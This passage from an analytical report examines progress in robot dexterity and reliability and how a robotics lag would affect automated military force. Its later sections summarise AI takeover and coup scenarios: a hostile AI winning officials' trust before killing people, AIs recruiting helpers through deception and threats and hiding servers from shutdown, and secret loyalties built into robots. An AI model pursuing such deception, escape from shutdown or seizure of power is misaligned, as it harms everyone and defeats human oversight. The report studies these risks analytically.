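All three navigation tasks are in the top two grades, but only one of the 11 object-handling tasks is, warehouse picking. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking is a simple task, and the owner can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan robot picks items from storage at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle one. From their interviews, Rivière and Denain estimate that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

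Furniture assembly is much further behind. In the best demonstration found, the robot positioned wooden planks and a person drove all the screws. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a PC case, where there is little room to see or reach, though robots had plugged connectors into easy-to-reach ports. The battery maker CATL claimed that humanoids plug flexible cables into its battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. This suggests the PC task may be closer to being solved than its grade implies, though a battery pack on a production line is always in the same place.

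Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't regard this as the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day, but the longer hours make up for only some of the difference. In 20 hours, a robot working at a third of human speed does 6.7 hours of human work, nearly a full shift, while one working at a tenth of human speed does only two. Slowness matters less in a home, where the owner can go out and leave the robot folding laundry.

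They consider transfer the main bottleneck. Most of the robots they reviewed had trained on one task in one place, and a factory that needs only one task can usually buy a conventional machine that does it better. Laundry and tidying were the exceptions. Robots from Physical Intelligence had tidied bedrooms in homes not in their training data and folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. But nobody had tested some harder kinds of transfer, such as loading a dishwasher that was nearly full or cleaning a plate after the food had dried.

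### Holson's household challenges

Holson's 15 tasks, which Brooks had used as examples of what robots couldn't do, show how fast demonstrations are improving. In Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), a robot could win a medal by doing a task without human control in an uncut video at normal speed, taking at most ten times as long as Holson had. He chose tasks that seemed to need stronger fingers, more precision or a sense of touch, such as using a key or spreading peanut butter. He expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest tasks, and guessed that hanging up a dress shirt was three to ten years away.

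Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of Holson's 15 tasks within months, without force sensors, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Holson told the magazine that a camera near the fingers seems to let the robot judge force from how the rubber fingertips and the object deform. He had badly underestimated what cameras and simple grippers could do.

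Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the robots won medals but succeeded in only 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks. The company had adapted its general model to each task, usually with less than nine hours of new recordings. A similar model without earlier robot training succeeded at none of the tasks. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules.

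The robots had the skills for most of the tasks, but they weren't dependable at them. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time would complete two such chores in a row only about 27% of the time. Holson warned that a different table, light or sock might make it fail. He thinks each step towards handling more variety takes about ten times as much data, so nine hours of recordings would become 90 and then 900. He now thinks home robots are at least six years away, whereas before these results he would have said at least 15.

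Holson's harder set, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, includes catching an egg, hammering in a nail, putting a cover on a duvet and opening a granola bar. Robots had not completed the set by August 2026. That month, Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* reported that humanoids at a robot sports event had broken sprint records but struggled to hammer nails.

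Figure, an American humanoid maker, published a better test of transfer in September 2026. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure's robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes where they had never trained. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for the same kind of model without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. The company ran the trials itself and chose three tasks that robots were already fairly good at. The gain still suggests that broad training data can greatly improve transfer, although a 56% success rate is too low for a practical household cleaner.

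### What robots do at work

The robots that companies pay for are more reliable than this, because they have easier jobs. Physical Intelligence's *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (2026) includes figures from Ultra, a company whose robots pack online orders in customers' warehouses. One robot ran a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, remote staff controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Rivière and Denain cite DYNA Robotics, whose robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help and got 99.4% of them right.

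In factories, humanoids mostly load machines. BMW says Figure's robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding during a ten-month pilot in South Carolina. BMW first had to add safety barriers and improve the factory's wireless network. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech report on humanoids in car factories, calculates that the robot placed one part about every 50 seconds. It adds that carmakers publish almost no comparisons with human speed.

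City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen humanoids at a Chinese wheel-bearing plant handled over 60,000 parts in a year, with a success rate above 98%. They took 35 to 40 seconds to load each part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. At that pace, the worker would handle 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or about six weeks. The robots ran for only around 1,000 hours, apparently in total, so they must have spent most of the year switched off or in training. When they arrived, they couldn't hold the parts steadily and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. Oil on the floor, changing light and people walking past caused problems the developers hadn't met in the laboratory.

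Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks at an electronics factory in eight hours without an error. A robot that succeeded at 99.9% of tasks would have about a one-in-ten chance of doing this (0.999²²⁸³ ≈ 0.10). The G2 is therefore probably at least that reliable at this job, unless the company chose its best day to report.

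Robots can be reliable but still slow. Xinhua reports that robots made by Aitu, a sewing technology company, separated pieces of one kind of fabric correctly 97% of the time. A month earlier, Aitu's chief executive had told the Chinese news site 潮新闻, in *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), that the robots were only 20% to 30% as efficient as a worker. The site's reporters had often asked manufacturers to let them see humanoids at work, but every manufacturer they asked refused, usually saying that the robots were back in the laboratory for adjustment.

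Nearly all these figures come from companies that make or use the robots. Outsiders rarely check them, partly because they would need the robot, the objects and somebody to put everything back after each attempt. *Introducing PhAIL* describes an attempt at a fairer test. Four openly available models controlled the same arm as it moved items from one bin to another, and the person running the trials didn't know which model was in use. In the April 2026 results, the best model worked at 5% of human speed and needed help about every four minutes. This is weak evidence about products such as Ultra's, which their makers have tuned to one job for months, but better evidence of what a buyer would get from a general model without that tuning.

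Robot makers don't agree on what to measure either. According to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*, the Chinese company AGIBOT proposes multiplying the number of active robots by their hours of autonomous work and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task. This would at least stop companies from advertising hours in which their robots did very little.

### How far driverless cars are a guide

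Driverless cars took 11 to 15 years to get from demonstration to public service, depending on what counts as the start of service. Holson points out that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Waymo had opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020.

Holson attributes the delay to reliability. Cars must be extremely reliable because a mistake can kill someone, and showing that they are takes a long time. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. A fleet that had never killed anyone would have to drive about 300 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred test cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 60 years. Developers can learn sooner from minor crashes and near misses, but they still have to find situations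 that come up once in a million miles and make the car handle them. Waymo also had to prepare for each new city, which slowed it further.

By the same statistics, a robot that packs boxes needs much less testing time. If it makes 3,000 picks without a mistake, the company that owns it can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 picks. At 500 picks an hour, the test takes six hours. Mistakes would also cost little, so the company could put the robot to work before it was very reliable and improve it on the job.

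But robots whose mistakes do little damage have also taken years to become useful. Warehouse picking is a closer precedent than driving, and *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes its history. In 2015, researchers trained a robot on 700 hours of grasping attempts, and it succeeded 80% of the time. Companies later reached 99% by having rooms full of robot arms practise for months. Warehouses often needed a higher rate, but getting from 99% to 99.99% was almost as hard as getting to 99%, and each unfamiliar product lowered the rate again. About a decade after the 80% result, Rivière and Denain concluded that robots were doing this job commercially.

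Delivery robots are a similar case, and they show that low stakes don't guarantee a short delay. They can usually stop safely when confused, but Rivière and Denain found them still restricted to small zones, where they occasionally got stuck in the middle of the road.

But neither precedent included an AI with human-level judgement. In the early picking systems, 40% of failed grasps needed a person to stop the line, fix the problem and restart the line, so recovery took about six minutes on average. Picking errors caused long delays mainly because the robot couldn't deal with them alone.

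### A supervisor that can recover

Binder thinks a 99.9% success rate would be good enough if an AI handled the failures. At 500 operations an hour, a robot with that rate fails once every two hours. A person would have to stay nearby to deal with the failures, which makes the robot much less useful. But an AGI could watch thousands of robots at once.

Let r be the number of operations in an hour of running, q the share that fail, and t the hours needed to recover from a failure. Then the share of time lost to failures is

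rqt / (1 + rqt)

For 500 operations an hour, this gives:

| Success rate | Time between failures | Time lost if recovery takes 6 minutes | Time lost if recovery takes 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 12 minutes | 33% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 2 hours | 5% | 0.4% |
| 99.99% | 20 hours | 0.5% | 0.04% |

A robot that succeeds 99% of the time and recovers from each failure in 30 seconds loses slightly less time than one that succeeds 99.9% of the time but waits six minutes for a person after each failure. Faster recovery could therefore replace a tenfold reduction in the failure rate, which took the developers of picking robots years to achieve.

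The best evidence for Binder's argument is that companies already run robots this way, with people supervising. Ultra's remote staff step in when the control policy gets stuck. The company 1X, which sells a home robot called NEO, plans to let owners book a remote expert for jobs the robot can't yet do. These supervisors are remote workers, so an AGI could by definition do their job, and it could start as soon as it existed and work much more cheaply.

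Today's models are poorer supervisors than people. In Anthropic's tests, supervision by language models made a control policy worse at familiar tasks (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026, *Claude plays robotics*). Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, interfered too often and did worse than two older Claude models. On three tasks the policy could never do by itself, the newer Claude models could usually tell it was going wrong, but most couldn't correct it. Only Mythos Preview solved a significant share.

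GPT-6 Astra did better in the tests by Du and colleagues, later correcting 57.7% of the failures they analysed. If a robot corrected errors at that rate in the 20-step job with 95% success per step, it would finish about 65% of the time instead of 36%. That would be a large improvement but still far from enough for a robot working unattended, though an AGI should do better.

An AGI supervisor could also help robots transfer to new settings. If a robot arrived at a factory where a cabinet had an unfamiliar latch, an AGI could work out what the latch was, operate the arm slowly until it opened, and use the recordings to train a faster control policy. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of recordings for most of Holson's tasks, which ten robots practising at once could collect in under an hour. Two more of Holson's tenfold steps would raise that to 900 hours, which 100 robots could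 collect in nine. Getting the robots into enough different rooms would be harder, because 900 hours with the same latch would teach them little about other latches.

### When the first error costs too much

Recovery works when the supervisor notices the failure, there is time to act, and the robot can undo the damage. A package that falls onto a conveyor meets all three conditions. Other errors don't, and Knuhtsen and colleagues warn that the actions people pay to have robots perform are often irreversible.

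Time is the condition most likely to improve with better AI. A glass that slips off a kitchen counter reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. Berman and colleagues report that language models could decide only once every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without extended reasoning, and they paused the simulation so the models could keep up. A faster model, or a small network working under an AGI, might catch the glass. But if a drill has already gone through a water pipe when someone notices the mistake, reacting quickly can only limit the flooding.

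Some failures are hard to notice. If a robot pushes an electrical connector almost all the way in, the machine containing it may pass its first test and overheat months later. The supervisor would record a success and the robot would repeat the mistake, much like the agent with the faulty checking program in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Factories can reduce this risk by pulling on each connector or measuring its resistance, but each check takes time and somebody has to think of it first.

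A reliability of 99.9% is far too low where an error can injure someone. At that rate, a robot that does 500 operations an hour for 20 hours a day fails ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. If only one failure in 1,000 hurt somebody, each robot would injure three or four people a year. Companies can avoid most of these injuries by keeping people out of the area, as Amazon does with Vulcan. They can't do that in a hospital or a home, so the long history of driverless cars is probably a better guide to those settings than to warehouses.

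Even a harmless error can be expensive if other machines have to wait. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that stopping a car factory can cost $2 million an hour. At that rate, a six-minute stop costs $200,000, and a 30-second recovery costs about $17,000. A robot that failed every two hours would be far too unreliable for such a line, unless the factory kept a small stock of parts between stations so that the other stations could keep working.

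Binder's plan to deploy imperfect robots and let AGI correct them is therefore well suited to packing, sorting and loading, where somebody can pick up a dropped part. It is much less suited to connecting high-voltage equipment or repairing a running chemical plant. For those jobs, an AGI could have robots practise on copies of the equipment, design safer tools, or leave the dangerous step to a person. All of these take longer than deploying a robot and correcting its mistakes.

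## What a lag would mean for how soon automated force could exist

As long as robots can't do the hard physical jobs, a government or an AI that wants to use force needs people to do them, and those people can refuse. Automated force, meaning armed capability that can operate and sustain itself without the cooperation of many people, would end that dependence. Binder expects a fully automated economy to need no workers to build its weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them. How soon this could happen depends on the design delay and on which military jobs have to be done without people.

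### Which military jobs need hands

Flying, driving and sensing need little dexterity, and robots are already much better at moving around than at handling objects. Planning, communications and image analysis are remote work, so an AGI could do them by definition.

More of the work on the ground needs hands. Loading and refuelling are probably the easiest, because designers can give cargo and fuel fittings standard shapes. Repair is harder, since faults vary and mechanics often reach into spaces they can't see. A convoy could drive itself, but someone would still have to unpack it at a site unprepared for robots. Military construction raises the same difficulties as civilian building, such as joining pipes and cables on rough ground.

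Holding a building involves both easy and hard jobs. Machines with little dexterity might keep people out of a power station, but running the station takes technicians. In an occupied building, robots would have to open doors, climb stairs and move people without injuring them. Making equipment depends on the whole industrial economy, from mines to chip factories. In Cotra and Lee, Lee names jobs in that economy that still require people, such as mining, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and connecting fibres in crawl spaces.

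A military could avoid some repairs by using cheap machines and discarding them when they broke. This would move work from the field to factories, which suit robots better, but the factories would have to make many more machines.

### How many people uncrewed machines need

Uncrewed aircraft can need a large staff on the ground. In 2016, Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted an executive at the aircraft maker Aurora Flight Sciences as saying that uncrewed systems took more people to operate than crewed ones. The Droning Company's *Army Unmanned Drones Taking Too Much Manpower* reports that the US Army's Apache helicopter companies had just over 30 people, while its Grey Eagle drone companies had 135 or more. The two kinds of company may differ in how many aircraft they fly and how much support they get from other units, so these figures don't prove that a drone needs four times as many people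 as a helicopter.

An AGI could replace some of these people immediately. The Army typically had two soldiers operating each drone remotely from a ground station. If a company kept a dozen drones in the air around the clock, with three shifts of operators, 72 of its 135 people would be operators. The other 63 would do other work, much of it presumably hands-on.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, found similar needs elsewhere. In 2020, its *Unmanned Aerial Systems* reported that the Air Force had too few pilots and sensor operators for its uncrewed aircraft, and that shift work and intense operations were wearing them out. That shortage gives the Air Force a strong reason to automate the controls. But in 2018, GAO had described the people who launch, navigate and recover the Navy's uncrewed systems as "integral" to their operation. An AGI could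 do the navigating, but launching and recovering the systems may require manual work.

Staffing may have fallen since those reports, but they show that a machine with no pilot on board still needs people, and that an AGI without good robots would mainly replace the people who work at screens.

### How independent the force has to be

A force in which no person steers or aims could exist soon after AGI, or even before it. To stay in the field for months without people, it would also need robots that could load, refuel and repair, though it could use spare parts people had made earlier. To replace its losses indefinitely, it would need its own mines, refineries, power stations and chip factories.

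In January 2026, Cotra proposed a test for the most demanding kind of independence. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. AIs that could do the work but had not yet taken over the machinery might fail this test. If people had been maintaining the power stations, for example, the AIs might struggle to build the necessary robots before the electricity failed.

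Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. In Cotra and Lee, Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. But he thinks an AI could run a whole society through willing people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he hopes people would refuse.

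Cotra and Lee also discuss how many people the AIs would need in the meantime. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. She can imagine this falling to thousands, with millions of robots doing the rest. Lee doubts it, because even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would still have to be there to do the last 1%.

### What takeover and coup scenarios assume about robots

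Analyses of how AI could seize power, or help people seize it, make different assumptions about robots, so a lag would affect them differently.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar with Lukas Finnveden, describes three ways people could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into autonomous military robots that would pass security tests and later carry out a coup. A few insiders could keep for themselves AI systems with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion and hacking. The plotters would need far fewer human helpers than in the past.

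Replacing an army requires capable robots, so a ten-year lag would delay full replacement by about ten years. It would do less to prevent a coup that used a small number of armed vehicles. A coup may be over within days, before much needs repair, and mechanics who knew nothing of the plot could have routinely serviced the vehicles beforehand. A lag would hardly affect insiders who relied on strategy and persuasion, at least until they needed people to enforce their orders.

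In the darker ending of AI 2027, a detailed scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, a hostile AI far more capable than an AGI exists by November 2027. In 2028 the US and China set up special economic zones, where the AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to tell very well-paid displaced workers how to build factories. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. The AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

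A million a month is 12 million a year. That is within Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year if demand surged, but the estimate is for 2030, not 2028. AI 2027 justifies its faster schedule by assuming that superintelligent AI designs the robots and manages the conversion of existing factories. It allows about a year to design the robots and build them in quantity. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview summary, likewise reports that he expects a superintelligence to create a robot economy in months.

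Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the AI in its scenario waits until 2030 to kill people because by then it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. A ten-year lag in robotics would postpone the killing, since an AI that still needed human technicians would destroy itself by killing them.

A lag would not necessarily postpone the loss of control, though. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month when people have any plausible chance of controlling their future, and the robot boom comes afterwards. At that point people could still "pull the plug" if the AI tried to seize power openly. Instead, the AI gives good advice, lobbies and trades favours until senior officials depend on it, none of which requires robots. But with a ten-year lag, the AI would have to keep people's trust for about ten more years while they ran its power stations.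 They would have many more chances to discover what it was doing and switch it off.

Holden Karnofsky assumes less about robots in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagines an AI around 2036 that has no body but can do anything a person could do remotely. He estimates that whoever trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, which is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. He asks whether the AIs would win if they turned on people, and sets aside why they would do so.

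Karnofsky gives no date for capable robots. In his scenario, human helpers do much of what robots would otherwise do. The AIs recruit them with deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment later, and the helpers rent property and servers so that the AIs have somewhere safe from shutdown. He also expects companies and armed forces to have already put AIs in charge of many vehicles and weapons, because this is profitable or useful, but he doesn't think the argument depends on it.

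Even with a ten-year lag, AIs could recruit helpers, make money and break into computers. Building large amounts of military equipment would be much slower, because the AIs would need a big human workforce, and it is harder to hide a large factory's purpose from its workers than a rented server's purpose from the company renting it out. With such a lag, Karnofsky's conclusion therefore holds mainly if the AIs can take over existing weapons. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that he also leaves out geopolitics and the general messiness of real events. That objection is stronger if the lag is long, because the AIs would have to keep millions of people in rival countries cooperating throughout it.

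### A one-year delay and a ten-year delay

Suppose AGI arrives and engineers need one more year to develop robots that can do most physical work. Forethought expects that making millions of humanoids would take years even after engineers had perfected the design. If production followed Binder's model, there would be roughly 20 million of these robots about five years after AGI. If the design took ten years instead, there would be none by then, though there would be plenty of clumsier robots. The table compares the two cases five years after AGI, using rough judgements rather than model outputs.

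| Function | One-year design delay | Ten-year design delay |
|---|---|---|
| Flying, driving and sensing | AI | AI |
| Loading and refuelling | Robots | People, with robots at sites built for them |
| Repair | Mostly robots, with people for the most awkward faults | Mostly people, with AI finding the faults |
| Supply and construction | Mostly robots | AI drives the vehicles, people do most of the handling |
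| Holding buildings | Robots and a small staff | People, with machines keeping watch |
| Making equipment | Robots and people, with the human share falling fast | Mostly people, directed by AI |

In the one-year case, people's refusal to cooperate would be a strong check on war production for perhaps two or three years, then weaken as robots took over one industry after another. A small force could become independent of its support staff sooner, because it wouldn't have to wait for millions of robots. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If a capable robot could replace one person, the same number of capable robots could staff more than 100 units the size of the Army's drone companies. The time needed to build millions of robots would therefore do little to prevent a coup by a government that bought the first good ones, although its robot force would still depend on people for fuel,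 parts and new machines.

In the ten-year case, people could stop a long war by refusing to work, because vehicles would need repairs within weeks or months and most replacements would come from factories staffed by people. A country's military strength would also still depend on its population. Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, which could let a small country overtake a much larger one. No country could gain that advantage during a long lag, because no country's economy would be growing without workers.

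But the check could disappear quickly once the lag ended. After ten years of AI-directed work, industry could be several times larger, and factories could switch to the new robots as soon as the designs were ready. The build-up might then take much less than four years. A long lag would give governments more time to prepare before robots arrived, but perhaps less time to react afterwards.

### How much refusal could stop

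Refusal matters most when the people who refuse are hard to replace, which depends on how many workers the force needs. Suppose a country has 50 million adults. If the armed forces and the industry behind them need ten million workers, one adult in five has to cooperate, and a large strike could stop them. If they need only 5,000, one adult in 10,000 is enough, and even a very unpopular government could probably find that many. Cotra similarly argues that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people to take over, a small number who are willing or coerced could be enough.

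An AGI could also make workers easier to replace. A ruler whose mechanics went on strike could hire people with no training and have an AI talk them through the repairs. In her introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez describes a superintelligence coaching unskilled workers by phone as a possible step towards a robot economy. Welders and others whose manual skills take practice would be harder to replace, so they would keep some bargaining power.

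Even a long lag in robot dexterity would not preserve soldiers' power to refuse to fire on crowds. Soldiers have sometimes refused, and rulers have had to take that possibility into account. If an AI steers and aims the weapons, no soldier is at the controls to refuse. Mechanics, loaders and factory workers could still refuse to do their jobs, but they would be further from the violence, and many might not know what the machines they worked on would be used for.

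People also have to see a reason to refuse. The workers in AI 2027 don't strike, because the pay is excellent, the AI seems helpful and each government believes it is defending itself against the other. If people do object, a ruler can threaten them. Rulers have often run mines, railways and armies with workers who had little choice, and an AI that watched every worker through a headset could make slow work or sabotage harder to hide. Binder notes that rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore most of their people. Cotra also thinks it plausible that AI could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

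A long lag would also give people time to build the machines themselves. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America’s Military Buying in 2026?* reports that US officials have cancelled several nearly complete uncrewed programmes because they believe they can buy such equipment quickly and cheaply off the shelf. Progress is uneven, and according to Defense Daily's *GAO Recommends Navy Improve Drone Development Via Reorganization, Iterative Approach*, GAO found in March 2025 that the Navy still hadn't taken some important steps to develop robotic systems faster. But over ten years, armed forces could easily acquire large uncrewed fleets for ordinary military reasons, and a faction or an AI that gained control of the fleets' software would not have to build its own force.

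The staff of such a fleet could refuse to service it, but the machines would keep working until they ran out of fuel or broke down. If the fighting lasted a week, the refusal could come too late. A refusal would be more effective against a government that had to use the fleet for years, or against an AI that also needed power stations and chip factories.

A lag would still offer some protection despite these limits. An AI or a ruler who depends on millions of people has to keep them fed, paid or frightened, and has to hide any hostile plan from all of them. Any of those workers might also talk to a journalist or damage a machine. But it may be hard to tell how much of this protection remains. Cotra expects a period in which robots do much of the work, people still help in scattered places, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are. Workers considering a strike then couldn't be sure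 whether it would stop the machines or only show that the machines could run without people.
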